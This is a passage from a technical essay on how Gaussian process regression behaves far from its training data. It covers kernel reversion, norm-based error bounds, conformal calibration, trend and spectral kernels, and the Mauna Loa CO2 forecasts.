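| 2 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.64 | −0.40 to 2.18 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.23 | 0.97 | −1.71 to 2.18 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.02 | 1.00 | −1.98 to 2.02 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −2.00 to 2.00 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −2.00 to 2.00 | 100 |

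For the first length-scale beyond the data, the interval widens fast enough to contain the line y = x. By x = 3 it has almost stopped widening, but the error continues to grow. At x = 10 the interval is about −2 to 2 and the true value is 10. A larger prior variance only moves the failure farther from the data. With a prior standard deviation of 10, the interval levels off at about −20 to 20, and the line leaves it near x = 20.

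The large standard deviation still correctly indicates that the data provide little information about these inputs. By x = 3 the variance is 95 percent of its prior value, and a user who stopped there would avoid the worst errors. But the standard deviation can't be used to estimate the size of those errors, because it is the same at x = 10, where the error is 10, and at x = 100, where the error is 100.

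A Bayesian would reply that the user chose the wrong prior. Under a prior with mean 0 and variance 1 at every input, the chance of a value as large as 10 at x = 10 is below one in 10²². Anyone who would not be astonished by such a value should have used a different prior, perhaps one that allows for a trend. *Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021), which uses GPs in nuclear physics, gives the same advice after a similar demonstration, in which the true function was a straight line plus a cosine and the fifteen noisy data points lay between −1 and 1. Far outside that range, the prediction reverted to the prior mean of zero.

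This is fair as logic, but the measurements themselves give the user no reason to change the prior. A standard measure of how surprising they are is

β = (**y** − **m**)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (**y** − **m**)

which on average equals the number of measurements if the model is correct. For the three points on the line, β is 1.6, so they are less surprising than three typical draws from the prior. Near the data, the model passes every check. A user may have chosen its kernel because it interpolates well, without ever considering what it implies at x = 10.

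Journel's and Yamamoto's alternatives do no better here. Ordinary kriging estimates the mean as 0.5 and adds the uncertainty of that estimate to the prior variance, which gives an interval of about −2.1 to 3.1 at x = 10. Yamamoto's measure, with the correction for negative weights that da Rocha and Yamamoto use, gives −0.5 to 1.5. Indicator kriging spreads its probability over the observed values, so it assigns none above 1 unless the user adds an assumption about the tail. A measure based on how much the data values differ can be a better guide among the data, but far outside them it reproduces the range already observed.

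Some practitioners therefore prefer not to predict far from the data. Scheidegger's (2026) lecture script, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, covers GPs as fast substitutes for economic models that are slow to compute. He points out that the band far from the data is exactly the prior's, and considers it safest to flag and refuse any query outside the convex hull of the training inputs. The convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the training inputs. With one input variable, it is the interval from the smallest training value to the largest.

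A rule that rejects inputs outside the convex hull of the training data doesn't depend on the kernel, so a bad length-scale can't affect it. But it would accept an input in the middle of a wide gap between two clusters, where the GP's variance gives a warning, and it would reject one just past the last data point, where the GP still predicts well. Checking both the hull and the variance would catch more cases than either check alone.

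### Student-t processes

A Student-t process makes the variance depend on the outputs while remaining Bayesian. The function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a multivariate Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. The degrees of freedom, ν, determine how heavy the tails are, and the process approaches a GP as ν grows. In *Student-t Processes as Alternatives to Gaussian Processes*, Shah, Wilson and Ghahramani (2014) derive the process by treating the covariances as uncertain and averaging over them. They report that it needs no more computation than a GP and is especially useful when the covariance structure changes.

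As *Hypervolume-based Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization with Student-t Processes* (2016) sets out, the predictive mean is identical to that of a GP with the same kernel and parameters. The variance is the GP's multiplied by a factor:

Student-t variance = GP variance × (ν + β − 2) / (ν + n − 2)

Here n is the number of measurements and β is the measure of surprise defined above, with the noise treated as part of the kernel. If β is larger than n, the measurements are more surprising than expected and every interval widens. *Upgrading from Gaussian Processes to Student's-T Processes* (2018) notes that the variance falls below the GP's if β is smaller than n.

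This fixes the problem in the example of the flat and wild functions. With ν = 5, the standard deviation at x = 1 is 0.46 for the flat function and 20 for the wild one, whereas the GP gives 0.60 for both. But the same factor multiplies the variance at every input, so the fix doesn't help when a function is flat in one region and wild in another, which was the geostatisticians' main concern.

It doesn't help with the straight line either. The variance still saturates, now at the prior variance times the factor, and the mean still returns to zero. Because the three measurements on the line are less surprising than expected, the factor is 0.77 and the intervals shrink. At x = 10 the 95 percent interval is −1.75 to 1.75, slightly narrower than the GP's. The heavier tails make the true value less improbable. The chance of a value of 10 or more is about one in two million, far higher than under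 the GP. A Bayesian could count that as progress, but a user who relies on the interval would still be wrong by as much as before.

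## The case for turning the variance into a guaranteed error bound

Control engineers accept much of this criticism. When they design a controller for a robot arm, they have to know how wrong the model of the arm may be, and they can't determine that from the GP's standard deviation alone. They therefore multiply the standard deviation by a factor they can justify with a proof.

*Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) explains what such a proof must show. The unknown function is fixed, and only the measurement noise is random. The band around the prediction must contain the function at every input at once, with a probability of, say, 99 percent. The functions inside the band form an uncertainty set, and robust control methods look for a controller that works for all of them. A very large set leads to poor control or leaves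 no solution, so the factor multiplying the standard deviation has to be small as well as proven.

A guaranteed error bound is stronger than Bayesian coverage, which is an average over functions drawn from the prior. It also requires an assumption, usually a limit on the function's norm, because an arbitrary function could take any value between and beyond the measurements.

### How a kernel measures the size of a function

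Every kernel has a space of functions that belongs to it, the reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Its building blocks are the bumps described earlier. If we fix one input z, then k(·, z) is a bump centred on z, and the space contains all weighted sums of such bumps, together with the limits of those sums. For f = Σ aᵢ k(·, zᵢ) and g = Σ bⱼ k(·, uⱼ), the inner product and the norm are

⟨f, g⟩ = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ k(zᵢ, uⱼ)

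‖f‖ = √⟨f, f⟩

The norm grows with both the size and the roughness of the function. For the squared exponential kernel with a prior variance and length-scale of 1, a single bump of height 1 has norm 1, and a bump of height 10 has norm 10. A function that climbs from −1 to 1 has a norm of at least 1.5 if the climb takes two length-scales, at least 4.1 if it takes half a length-scale, and at least 20 if it takes a tenth.

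Setting g = k(·, x) in the inner product gives Σ aᵢ k(zᵢ, x), which is f(x). This is the reproducing property: the inner product of f with the bump at x is the value of f at x. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which an inner product never exceeds the product of the two norms, then gives

|f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ √k(x, x)

The square root is the prior standard deviation at x. So anyone who assumes that ‖f‖ is at most B has already assumed that the function stays within B prior standard deviations of zero at every input. (If the prior mean isn't zero, f is the departure from it.)

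### The worst case without noise

Suppose the measurements are exact. The GP prediction at x∗ is a weighted sum of the measured values, Σ wᵢ f(xᵢ), with weights **w** = K⁻¹k∗. Apply the same weights to the bumps, and call what is left over r:

r = k(·, x∗) − Σ wᵢ k(·, xᵢ)

By the reproducing property, the prediction error is the inner product of f and r:

f(x∗) − Σ wᵢ f(xᵢ) = ⟨f, r⟩

Its size is therefore at most ‖f‖ ‖r‖. Multiplying out the squared norm of r gives

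‖r‖² = k(x∗, x∗) − k∗ᵀ K⁻¹ k∗

which is the predictive variance. Hence

|error at x∗| ≤ ‖f‖ × predictive standard deviation

There is no probability in this statement. It holds for every function in the space, however the user chose the inputs.

The bound also cannot be tightened. The function B r/‖r‖ has norm B and is zero at every training input, so the GP predicts zero everywhere. At x∗ the function equals B‖r‖, which is the bound. For instance, with one exact measurement of 0 at x = 0, the predictive standard deviation at x = 1 is 0.80, and some function of norm 1 fits that measurement and equals 0.80 at x = 1. A different function attains the bound at each input, so no single function is that far from the prediction everywhere.

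A Bayesian can interpret the standard deviation as the spread of plausible values under the prior, while a control engineer can use the same quantity as the largest possible error for a function of norm 1.

### No other method has a smaller worst case

Cho takes this further for interrupted time series, the design used in the handgun study described earlier. In this design, an event affects everyone at once, leaving no comparison group, so the estimate of its effect depends entirely on extrapolating the series from before the event.

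He proves that, with exact measurements, the GP's standard deviation equals the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve over functions of norm at most 1. The proof uses the function r/‖r‖ and its mirror image −r/‖r‖. Both are zero at every time before the event, so they produce identical data, and any method must return the same prediction for both. Their values at the target time differ by two standard deviations, so any prediction is off by at least one standard deviation for one of them. The GP's error never exceeds one standard deviation for any function of norm at most 1.

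The difficulty remains when the data are noisy, because two functions that agree at every training input produce the same noisy data on average. More measurements from before the event improve the fit to that period, but they help with the projection only to the extent that they rule out possible continuations of the series.

The measured values do make some difference to the worst case, although the standard GP formula ignores them. Any function that fits the data must have at least a certain norm, ρ, which is the norm of the GP's own prediction curve. Only the remainder of the norm is available for surprises elsewhere. Among functions of norm at most B that pass through the exact measurements, Cho shows that the possible values at x∗ run from the prediction minus h to the prediction plus h, with

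h = √(B² − ρ²) × predictive standard deviation

He estimates that the handgun ruling led to 15.1 additional background checks per 100,000 residents in Washington, D.C., over the following four months, with a 95 percent interval of 13.0 to 17.3. In simulations with 12 to 120 months of data and projections one year ahead, his 95 percent intervals contained the true value about 95 percent of the time or more, while those from a regression with a fixed linear trend contained it far less often than that. In both cases, the kernel included seasonal and linear terms, which suited the series.

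The optimality result compares methods by their error on the hardest function within a given norm bound, and even the smallest achievable worst-case error may be very large. The result doesn't apply if the true function has a larger norm than the user assumed or lies outside the space.

### A factor for noisy measurements

With noise, the predictive variance has two parts. Write **w** = (K + σ²I)⁻¹k∗ for the new weights and define r with them as before. Then

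predictive variance = ‖r‖² + σ² |**w**|²

where |**w**|² is the sum of the squared weights. The first part is the square of the worst error for a function of norm 1. The second is the variance that the measurement noise adds to the prediction. In the example with one observation at x = 0 and a noise variance of 0.01, noise accounts for 99 percent of the predictive variance at the observation, 0.6 percent at one length-scale and practically none at three.

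Most proofs nevertheless multiply the whole standard deviation by a single factor. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, gave the first such factor while studying how to find the maximum of an unknown function. It depends on the information gain, which measures how much the measurements reduce uncertainty about the function:

information gain = ½ ln det(I + K/σ²)

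Repeated measurements at one input add little to it, and measurements at inputs far apart add a lot. Let γ be the largest information gain that any arrangement of the same number of inputs could produce. If the noise never exceeds σ in size, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error is at most the standard deviation times

√(2‖f‖² + 300 γ ln³(t/δ))

at every input, where t is one more than the number of measurements and γ is the value for t measurements.

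The 300 and the cubed logarithm make this factor enormous. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, found a much smaller one by proving a sharper inequality for accumulated noise:

B + R √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

Here the noise must have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. The prior variance is at most 1, and the noise variance assumed in the model is close to 1.

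Even this bound was too cautious for many control engineers. γ is also hard to calculate, and the published formulas describe only how it grows. According to Fiedler and colleagues, engineers often replaced the proven factor with a convenient constant. The resulting controllers may work well, but they lose the guarantee that the theorem was meant to provide.

Fiedler and colleagues observed that an engineer usually needs the bound only after collecting the data, and can therefore use the actual information gain in place of the largest possible one. With the model's noise variance set to 1, their factor is

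B + R √(ln det(K + I) + 2 ln(1/δ))

*Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, a 2026 paper on fast approximations for control, takes the same approach and notes that bounds computed from the collected data are typically less conservative.

The factor has become much smaller in later papers, as an example shows. Suppose B is 1, the prior variance is 1, the noise never exceeds 1 in size, and a hundred measurements have been taken at x = 0. Suppose also that the region of possible inputs is wide enough that measurements spread across it could have been nearly independent. For a bound that holds with 95 percent probability, the factor of Srinivas and colleagues is about 2,150, that of Chowdhury and Gopalan is just under 10, and that of Fiedler and colleagues is 4.3. This last factor is so much smaller partly because a hundred measurements at one input carry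 little information.

The next improvement was to stop multiplying the noise and the missing data by the same factor. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, use

B ‖r‖ + noise term

where the noise term is roughly proportional to |**w**| and so becomes small far from the data. Fiedler and colleagues had proposed a similar bound in 2021, but its noise factor grows with the square root of the number of measurements. The newer one grows only logarithmically for noise with light tails. To make the bound hold everywhere, Teutsch and colleagues prove it on a fine grid of inputs and use the smoothness of the kernel to cover the spaces between grid points.

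Their method also allows other kinds of noise, including correlated noise and noise with heavier tails than a Gaussian. If the user knows only the noise variance, the factor grows with the square root of the number of grid points and can become too large to use. In tests with up to 1,000 random measurements and bounded noise, the new bounds gave a smaller uncertainty region than a widely used 2013 bound by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori in every setting. The 2021 bound with separate terms was up to 7.5 percent better than the new bounds when there were few measurements, but fell behind them as the data grew.

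### The guarantee far from the data

None of this progress helps with distant inputs. As x∗ moves away from the data, the standard deviation returns to its prior value and the noise term fades, so the best available bound becomes

|error| ≤ B × prior standard deviation

Far from the data, the prediction is the prior mean, so the error bound is the inequality that already followed from assuming B, without any measurements.

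Bounds with a single factor are worse than that. The table continues the example with a hundred measurements at x = 0. The third column gives the bound that uses the factor of 4.3. The fourth gives a bound that treats the function and the noise separately, which is easy here because the noise affects the prediction only through its average. Both bounds hold with 95 percent probability.

| Distance from the measurements | Standard deviation | Bound with a single factor | Bound with separate terms |
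|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 3.39 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 4.22 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 4.26 | 1.00 |

Since B is 1, the user already knew that the function lies between −1 and 1. The single-factor bound is tighter than that only within about a fifth of a length-scale of the measurements. At distance 3 it allows errors of 4.26, more than four times the maximum under the user's assumption, because it inflates an uncertainty that has nothing to do with noise. The bound with separate terms is still slightly informative at one length-scale, but beyond that it adds nothing to the assumption.

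Between densely measured inputs and the far region, the guarantee is informative. With an exact measurement half a length-scale away, the error is at most 0.47 B, less than half the limit that B alone gives. An engineer who moves outwards in small steps and measures along the way can stay in this zone.

Some recent proofs are explicitly limited to the region where data have been collected. In *Heteroscedastic Gaussian Process Q-learning for Sample-Efficient Experimentation*, Bloor, Mowbray and colleagues (2026) use GPs to learn how to run laboratory processes. Their error bound covers only the region that the experiments have explored, and it assumes a fixed kernel, although their algorithm refits the kernel.

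### Can anyone know B?

The guarantee holds only if B is large enough, but if B is too large, the band is too wide to use. Fiedler and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that B, unlike an arbitrary constant, has a clear meaning, and that engineers might derive it from knowledge of the system. They concede that a suitable value can be difficult to find, and they leave a general method for future work.

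Knowing the physical limits of a quantity isn't enough to bound its norm. An engineer may be certain that a valve position stays between −1 and 1, but a function within those limits can have a norm of 20 or more if it changes quickly. A norm bound does imply a range. For an input far from the data, the range is the useful part of the guarantee, and an engineer who already knows it doesn't need a GP to obtain it.

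The data can show that B is too small, but not that it is large enough. Suppose the true function is again the straight line f(x) = x, measured exactly at 0, 0.5 and 1. Any function through these three points has a norm of at least 1.29, so the data rule out B = 1. They are consistent with B = 2, which would put the value at x = 10 between about −1.5 and 1.5. The true value is 10, and any function in the space with that value there has a norm of at least 10, but the three measurements do not reveal this. Cho therefore calls the norm of the function to be extrapolated "a quantity the data cannot estimate".

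A straight line has no finite norm under the squared exponential kernel. Functions in the kernel's space can follow a line closely over a limited stretch, but the norm required grows with the length of the stretch. Cho shows that, whatever the length-scale, the norm must be at least the line's rise over that stretch, in prior standard deviations, divided by √2. B therefore has to keep increasing in the region where the standard deviation has levelled off.

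B also depends on the kernel. For 72 months of national background checks on handgun buyers, Cho calculates that a linear trend with a variance of 1 needs a norm of 3.52 with the squared exponential kernel alone, but only 0.96 with a kernel that adds seasonal and linear terms. A user who kept B at 1 after switching from the second kernel to the first would have a band less than a third as wide as the guarantee requires. These calculations and all the bounds above take the length-scale and other hyperparameters as given.

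Srinivas and colleagues point out a further tension with the Bayesian view. A function drawn at random from a GP prior with one of the usual kernels has an infinite norm with probability 1. The measure of surprise β from the discussion of Student-t processes shows why. With exact measurements, β is the squared norm of the GP's prediction curve, which is the smallest squared norm of any function through the same points. For a draw from the prior, β averages n after n measurements, and it keeps growing as n increases. So no finite B is right for the functions that a Bayesian considers typical. Neither result implies the other, because the Bayesian theorem covers rough random functions on average, while the norm bound covers every function in a smoother class.

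### Conformal prediction

Another way to justify a factor needs neither a norm bound nor a correct prior. Conformal prediction sets the factor from errors that the model has actually made. To apply it to a GP, the user sets aside some measurements for calibration, fits the GP to the rest, and calculates a score for each calibration measurement:

score = |measured value − prediction| / standard deviation of a new measurement

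With 99 calibration measurements and a target of 95 percent, the user takes the 95th smallest score as the factor q. The interval for a new measurement is the prediction plus or minus q standard deviations. If the GP's intervals were too narrow on the calibration data, q is large and widens them. *Conformal Approach To Gaussian Process Surrogate Evaluation With Coverage Guarantees* warns that GP intervals can be unreliable and develops a variant of this method that reuses the training data for calibration.

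The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the scores. The chance that it is among the 95 smallest, in which case the interval contains the new measurement, is at least 95 percent. This holds even if the kernel and the prior are wrong, although a bad model will produce wide intervals. The coverage is an average over new cases, so the intervals may be too narrow in one region and too wide in another.

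Exchangeability holds if the user draws all the inputs at random from the same source. It fails when the user extrapolates, because the new case is far from the calibration cases and there is no reason to expect its score to resemble theirs.

The straight-line example shows how badly this can fail. Suppose we fit the GP to the three points at 0, 0.5 and 1 with a noise variance of 0.01, as before, and calibrate it on 99 more exact measurements of the line between 0 and 1. The model interpolates very well, so every score is below 0.25, and so is q. At x = 10 the conformal interval therefore lies between −0.26 and 0.26, while the unadjusted GP interval runs from about −2 to 2. The true value is 10. Calibration narrowed the interval because the model predicted well between 0 and 1, where the user could check it.

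If new inputs come from a different but known distribution, the user can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to the calibration cases that resemble them. This works as long as such inputs could have appeared in the calibration data. If an input could not have appeared there, there are no cases to give weight to, and the only interval that keeps the guarantee is infinitely wide.

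## The case for priors that carry patterns beyond the data

Norm bounds and calibration adjust only the width of a GP's interval, but some machine learning researchers object to the prediction itself. A person who has seen twenty years of regular seasons expects them to continue, whereas the prediction of a GP with a squared exponential kernel and a length-scale short enough to follow the seasons returns to the prior mean within a year of the last observation.

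These researchers think the return to a constant shows that the model has failed to learn the pattern. Williams (2006), in the lecture slides *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, recalls David MacKay's question of whether the field threw out the baby with the bathwater by moving from neural networks to kernels and so giving up the ability to learn hidden features. Wilson and Adams (2013), in *Gaussian Process Kernels for Pattern Discovery and Extrapolation*, complain that most users either accept the squared exponential by default or find the pattern themselves and build it into the kernel by hand. In both cases, they write, the GP serves as a "smoothing" device.

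The remedy is a kernel under which distant values remain correlated, so that the measurements continue to inform the prediction.

### Trends

The simplest such kernel is the linear one,

k(x, x′) = a² + b² x x′

which describes straight lines whose intercept and slope are independent Gaussian variables with standard deviations a and b. The prior variance, a² + b²x², has no ceiling. Measurements reduce the uncertainty about the slope but never remove it, so the predictive variance far from the data grows with the square of the distance.

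Geostatisticians have a more flexible method, universal kriging. It adds a trend with unknown coefficients to an ordinary GP and estimates them from the data. For a straight-line trend, let h∗ be the column (1, x∗), let H be the matrix with a row (1, xᵢ) for each measurement, and write C for K + σ²I. Then

b̂ = (HᵀC⁻¹H)⁻¹ HᵀC⁻¹**y**

predictive mean = h∗ᵀb̂ + k∗ᵀC⁻¹(**y** − Hb̂)

predictive variance = k(x∗, x∗) − k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗ + uᵀ(HᵀC⁻¹H)⁻¹u

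where u = h∗ − HᵀC⁻¹k∗. The first two terms of the variance are the usual ones and level off at the prior variance. The last is the uncertainty about the trend. Far from the data u becomes (1, x∗), so this term also grows with the square of the distance.

The earlier example of three measurements at 0, 0.5 and 1 shows the drawback of each choice. Suppose the values come either from the line y = x, which gives 0, 0.5 and 1, or from the sine wave y = sin x, which gives 0, 0.48 and 0.84. The noise variance and the squared exponential kernel are the same as before, and the linear kernel has a = b = 1. The table gives the mean plus or minus two standard deviations at x = 10.

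| Model | Data from the line (true value 10) | Data from the sine wave (true value −0.54) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | −2.0 to 2.0 | −2.0 to 2.0 |
| Linear kernel | 7.2 to 12.5 | 5.6 to 10.9 |
| Universal kriging | −7.3 to 27.3 | −8.9 to 25.6 |

The linear kernel predicts the line very well but is wrong by more than six standard deviations for the sine wave, even though it fits the three sine measurements to well within the noise. The squared exponential fails on the line and succeeds on the sine wave, mainly because a sine wave never goes far from zero. Universal kriging's interval contains the true value both times, but it is 35 units wide. Its kernel lets the function deviate from the trend, so three measurements within a single length-scale constrain the slope only weakly. The slope estimate has a standard deviation of 0.90, compared with 0.14 under the linear kernel, which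 attributes everything except noise to the line.

### Patterns that repeat

A periodic kernel measures distance around a cycle:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−2 sin²(πr/p) / ℓ²)

Here r is again the distance between the inputs, p is the period, and ℓ sets how smooth the pattern is within a cycle. Inputs a whole number of periods apart have a correlation of exactly 1. If p, ℓ and the prior variance are all 1 and the noise variance is 0.01, one observation at x = 0 gives a standard deviation of 0.10 at x = 0, x = 1 and x = 1,000,000, and 0.99 at x = 0.5, half a period away. The variance therefore shows which parts of the cycle lack measurements, but it is the same in every cycle.

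This confidence depends on the period being right. If the true period is 1.01 and the user has fixed it at 1, the prediction is half a cycle out of step after about fifty cycles, but the interval is still as narrow as in the first cycle. The usual safeguard is to multiply the periodic kernel by a squared exponential with a long length-scale, which lets the pattern change slowly and eventually widens the interval to its prior width.

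### Very long length-scales

A user can also get trends from an ordinary kernel by making its length-scale very long. As the length-scale tends to infinity, the kernel looks flat across the data. Driscoll and Fornberg showed that, under certain conditions, the squared exponential prediction from exact measurements then tends to the polynomial that passes through the points. *Gaussian Process Regression in the Flat Limit* (2022) extends this kind of result to noisy data and shows that GP regression tends to either polynomial regression or spline regression, depending on the kernel.

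Part of the squared exponential kernel explains the polynomials. Expanding its square gives

exp(−r²/2ℓ²) = exp(−x²/2ℓ²) exp(xx′/ℓ²) exp(−x′²/2ℓ²)

and the middle factor is 1 + xx′/ℓ² + (xx′)²/2ℓ⁴ + …, a sum of kernels for constants, lines, parabolas and so on. As ℓ grows, the prior variance of each higher power shrinks faster than that of the one before, so the model uses a higher power only where the lower ones can't fit the data. The outer factors, which cause reversion, approach 1. A less smooth kernel leads to splines. In one dimension, the Matérn 3/2 kernel tends to the cubic spline, which continues as a straight line beyond the last data point.

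The next table illustrates the limit with three exact measurements of the line y = x, at x = 0, 0.5 and 1. The prior variance stays at 1, and the true value at x = 3 is 3.

| Length-scale | Predictive mean at x = 3 | Standard deviation | Error in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.96 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 2.27 | 0.18 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 2.93 | 0.006 | 12 |

The prediction improves, but the interval gets worse. With a length-scale of 10 and a prior variance of 1, a line this steep is very improbable, and the small remaining error is practically impossible under the model. Re-estimating the prior variance by maximum likelihood raises the standard deviation to 0.035, so the error falls to about two standard deviations. The same kernel can therefore revert to the prior mean or extrapolate a polynomial, depending on its length-scale. When the length-scale is ten times the width of the data,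 the kernel extrapolates a polynomial, even if the user did not intend it to.

### Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa

The best-known attempt to build a pattern into a GP is in Rasmussen and Williams's textbook. They modelled monthly carbon dioxide readings taken at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii from 1958 to the end of 2003, and forecast the years that followed. The concentration rises from year to year and swings with the seasons as northern vegetation grows and decays. Their kernel is a sum of terms, one for each feature of the data. The software project scikit-learn reproduces this kernel, with the book's fitted values, in *Gaussian process regression (GPR) on Mauna Loa CO2 data*.

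| Part | Kernel | Standard deviation (ppm) | Length-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term trend | squared exponential | 66 | 67 years |
| Seasons | periodic × squared exponential | 2.4 | pattern fades over 90 years |
| Medium-term irregularities | rational quadratic | 0.66 | 1.2 years |
| Noise | squared exponential, plus independent noise | 0.18 and 0.19 | 0.134 years, about seven weeks |

The rational quadratic kernel is a mixture of squared exponentials with many length-scales. The model infers the rising trend from the data, since the sum of kernels doesn't require one. The forecast continues both the rise and the seasonal pattern while its uncertainty band widens.

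The seasonal part has held up well, but the trend has not. The official annual mean concentration was 375.98 parts per million (ppm) in 2003 and 421.08 in 2023, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2024). A rough calculation with the book's fitted values and NOAA's annual means for 1959 to 2003 gives a forecast of about 405 ppm for 2023, with a 95 percent band from about 395 to 415. The actual value is well above that band. *Measuring the robustness of Gaussian processes to kernel choice* (2021) also finds that the 2006 analysis significantly underestimates current levels.

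Two other groups found the same weakness in similar models. Engels and Fonnesbeck (2022), in *Gaussian Process for CO2 at Mauna Loa*, fitted a close variant to the data before 2004 and asked when the concentration would first reach 400 ppm. The concentration reached that level in May 2013, but the upper edge of their band, two standard deviations above the prediction, did not reach it until May 2015. *Prediction performance after learning in Gaussian process regression* (2016) used only the data from 1995 to 2003. Several readings between 2004 and March 2016 fell outside its 99.7 percent band, though a wider band that allows for error in the estimated hyperparameters contained them.

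Engels and Fonnesbeck suggest that the zero prior mean is partly responsible, and the kernel supports this. The trend component is a squared exponential, so it reverts to the prior mean away from the data, though slowly because its length-scale is 67 years. The pull toward that mean is already noticeable twenty years beyond the data, which is less than a third of a length-scale. It would be stronger in scikit-learn's own refit, on data to 2001, where the trend's length-scale was 42 years.

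They also point out that the trend may be rising faster than a straight line, and NOAA's figures show that it is. The average increase was 1.2 ppm a year from 1963 to 1983, 1.6 from 1983 to 2003 and 2.3 from 2003 to 2023. The data up to 2003 probably did not contain enough information to predict this. A parabola fitted by least squares to the annual means for 1959 to 2003 gives 418 ppm for 2023, which is close to the actual value, but a cubic, which fits the same years slightly better, gives 402.

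Rasmussen (2024), in *Mauna Loa Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide Model*, replaces the earlier trend with a sum of random walks that start in 1750 at the pre-industrial level of 280 ppm. One is ordinary Brownian motion, which accounts for rough movements. Another integrates random noise three times to produce a very smooth curve. Its prediction continues the latest level, slope and curvature without turning back towards 280 ppm, and its variance keeps growing. With the fitted values, new randomness in the trend adds a standard deviation of 1.6 ppm over the ten years after the last reading and about 30 ppm over a century. Rasmussen also subtracts a constant from the periodic kernel so that the seasonal part averages zero over a year and can't absorb the trend.

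The resulting forecast in *Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide Growth Rate* (Rasmussen, 2025) is that the concentration will reach 450 ppm by October 2033, plus or minus 17 months, assuming no drastic action to cut emissions. Existing measurements cannot confirm that assumption because it concerns future policy.

### Spectral mixture kernels

Rasmussen and Williams chose the four parts of their kernel by looking at the data and using what they knew about the seasons. Wilson and Adams wanted the GP to learn such patterns from the data. They work with stationary kernels, which depend only on the difference between two inputs. By Bochner's theorem, every stationary kernel corresponds to a spectral density, which describes how much of the function's variation occurs at each frequency. For the squared exponential, that density is a Gaussian centred on frequency zero, so it has no peak at the frequency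 of a repeating pattern. Adding several such kernels with different length-scales doesn't create one, because all their densities are centred on zero.

Wilson and Adams use a mixture of Gaussians centred on other frequencies. With one input, this gives the spectral mixture kernel

k(r) = Σ w_q exp(−2π² v_q r²) cos(2π μ_q r)

Each component q is a cosine wave with frequency μ_q and weight w_q. The wave fades with distance over a length-scale of 1/(2π√v_q), so it lasts longer when v_q is smaller. A component with a period of one year and a √v_q of 0.0018 per year has a length-scale of about ninety years, like the seasonal part of the textbook model. With enough components, the mixture can approximate any stationary kernel as closely as the user likes.

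They tested it on synthetic patterns, airline passenger numbers and the Mauna Loa readings. In the Mauna Loa test they gave the kernel ten components and no information about trends or seasons. The fit used only seven components, and the later readings fell inside the 95 percent region. The hand-built kernel did worse on its own forecast, but the two forecasts covered different years, so the comparison is weak evidence of which would do better from the same starting point.

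The follow-up paper *GPatt* (2013) extends the kernel to several inputs by multiplying together one spectral mixture kernel per input. It also acknowledges that learning a covariance structure from a single function is difficult without assumptions. One such assumption, stationarity, matters far from the data because it makes the prior variance constant. A spectral mixture can therefore represent a rising trend only as part of a very slow wave, and its uncertainty interval still has a maximum width.

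Another approach is to search over combinations of simple kernels. *Probabilistic Programming with Gaussian Process Memoization* (2015) applied this search to the Mauna Loa data and most often found a sum of linear, periodic, squared exponential and noise kernels. The linear kernel gives the model a trend that doesn't revert to the prior mean.

### What the warning loses

All these kernels can improve predictions outside the data, but they change what the variance measures. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) examines how this affects the detection of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are improbable or impossible under the distribution that produced the training inputs.

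Suppose a model allows only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input. A few measurements near zero are enough to show that g is the right one. The model's predictions then have no uncertainty anywhere, including at inputs unlike any in the data. Bayesian uncertainty measures how much the functions that remain plausible differ from one another, and if the prior contained only a few functions, the data may leave just one.

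The squared exponential kernel behaves differently because its prior contains functions that agree near the data and do almost anything elsewhere. D'Angelo and Henning rewrite the predictive variance as

k(x∗, x∗) − Σ βᵢ k(x∗, xᵢ)

where β = (K + σ²I)⁻¹k∗. The first term is a constant. The second adds up a bump for each training point, much as a kernel density estimate does when it approximates the distribution of the training inputs. They conclude that the variance is roughly a constant minus the data density, which would explain why it is high at OOD inputs.

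The variance resembles a density estimate only roughly. A density estimate gives every point the same positive weight, whereas the βᵢ can differ and can be negative, although D'Angelo and Henning state that they never are negative. For the three measurements at 0, 0.5 and 1, the weights at x = 2 are 0.59, −1.73 and 1.76. The variance is also better at showing whether there are any data nearby than how many there are. In the earlier one-observation example, a single measurement removes 99 percent of the prior variance at its location and ten remove 99.9 percent, although the density there is ten times higher.

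Kernels derived from neural networks can lose even this. A very wide network with random weights behaves like a GP, and its kernel depends on the activation function, the simple nonlinear function that each unit applies. The most common choice, ReLU, returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. The resulting kernel for a network with one hidden layer is

k(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2π) √(k₀(x, x) k₀(x′, x′)) (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)

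where σ_b² and σ_w² are the prior variances of the network's biases and weights (the latter before scaling by width), k₀ is a linear kernel, and θ is the angle between the two inputs as k₀ measures it.

The density argument fails for this kernel because its prior variance changes with the size of the input and its covariance depends on angle more than on distance. This is clearest without biases, where two inputs in the same direction from the origin have a correlation of 1 however far apart they are. One exact measurement therefore determines the function along that whole ray, and the posterior variance there is zero.

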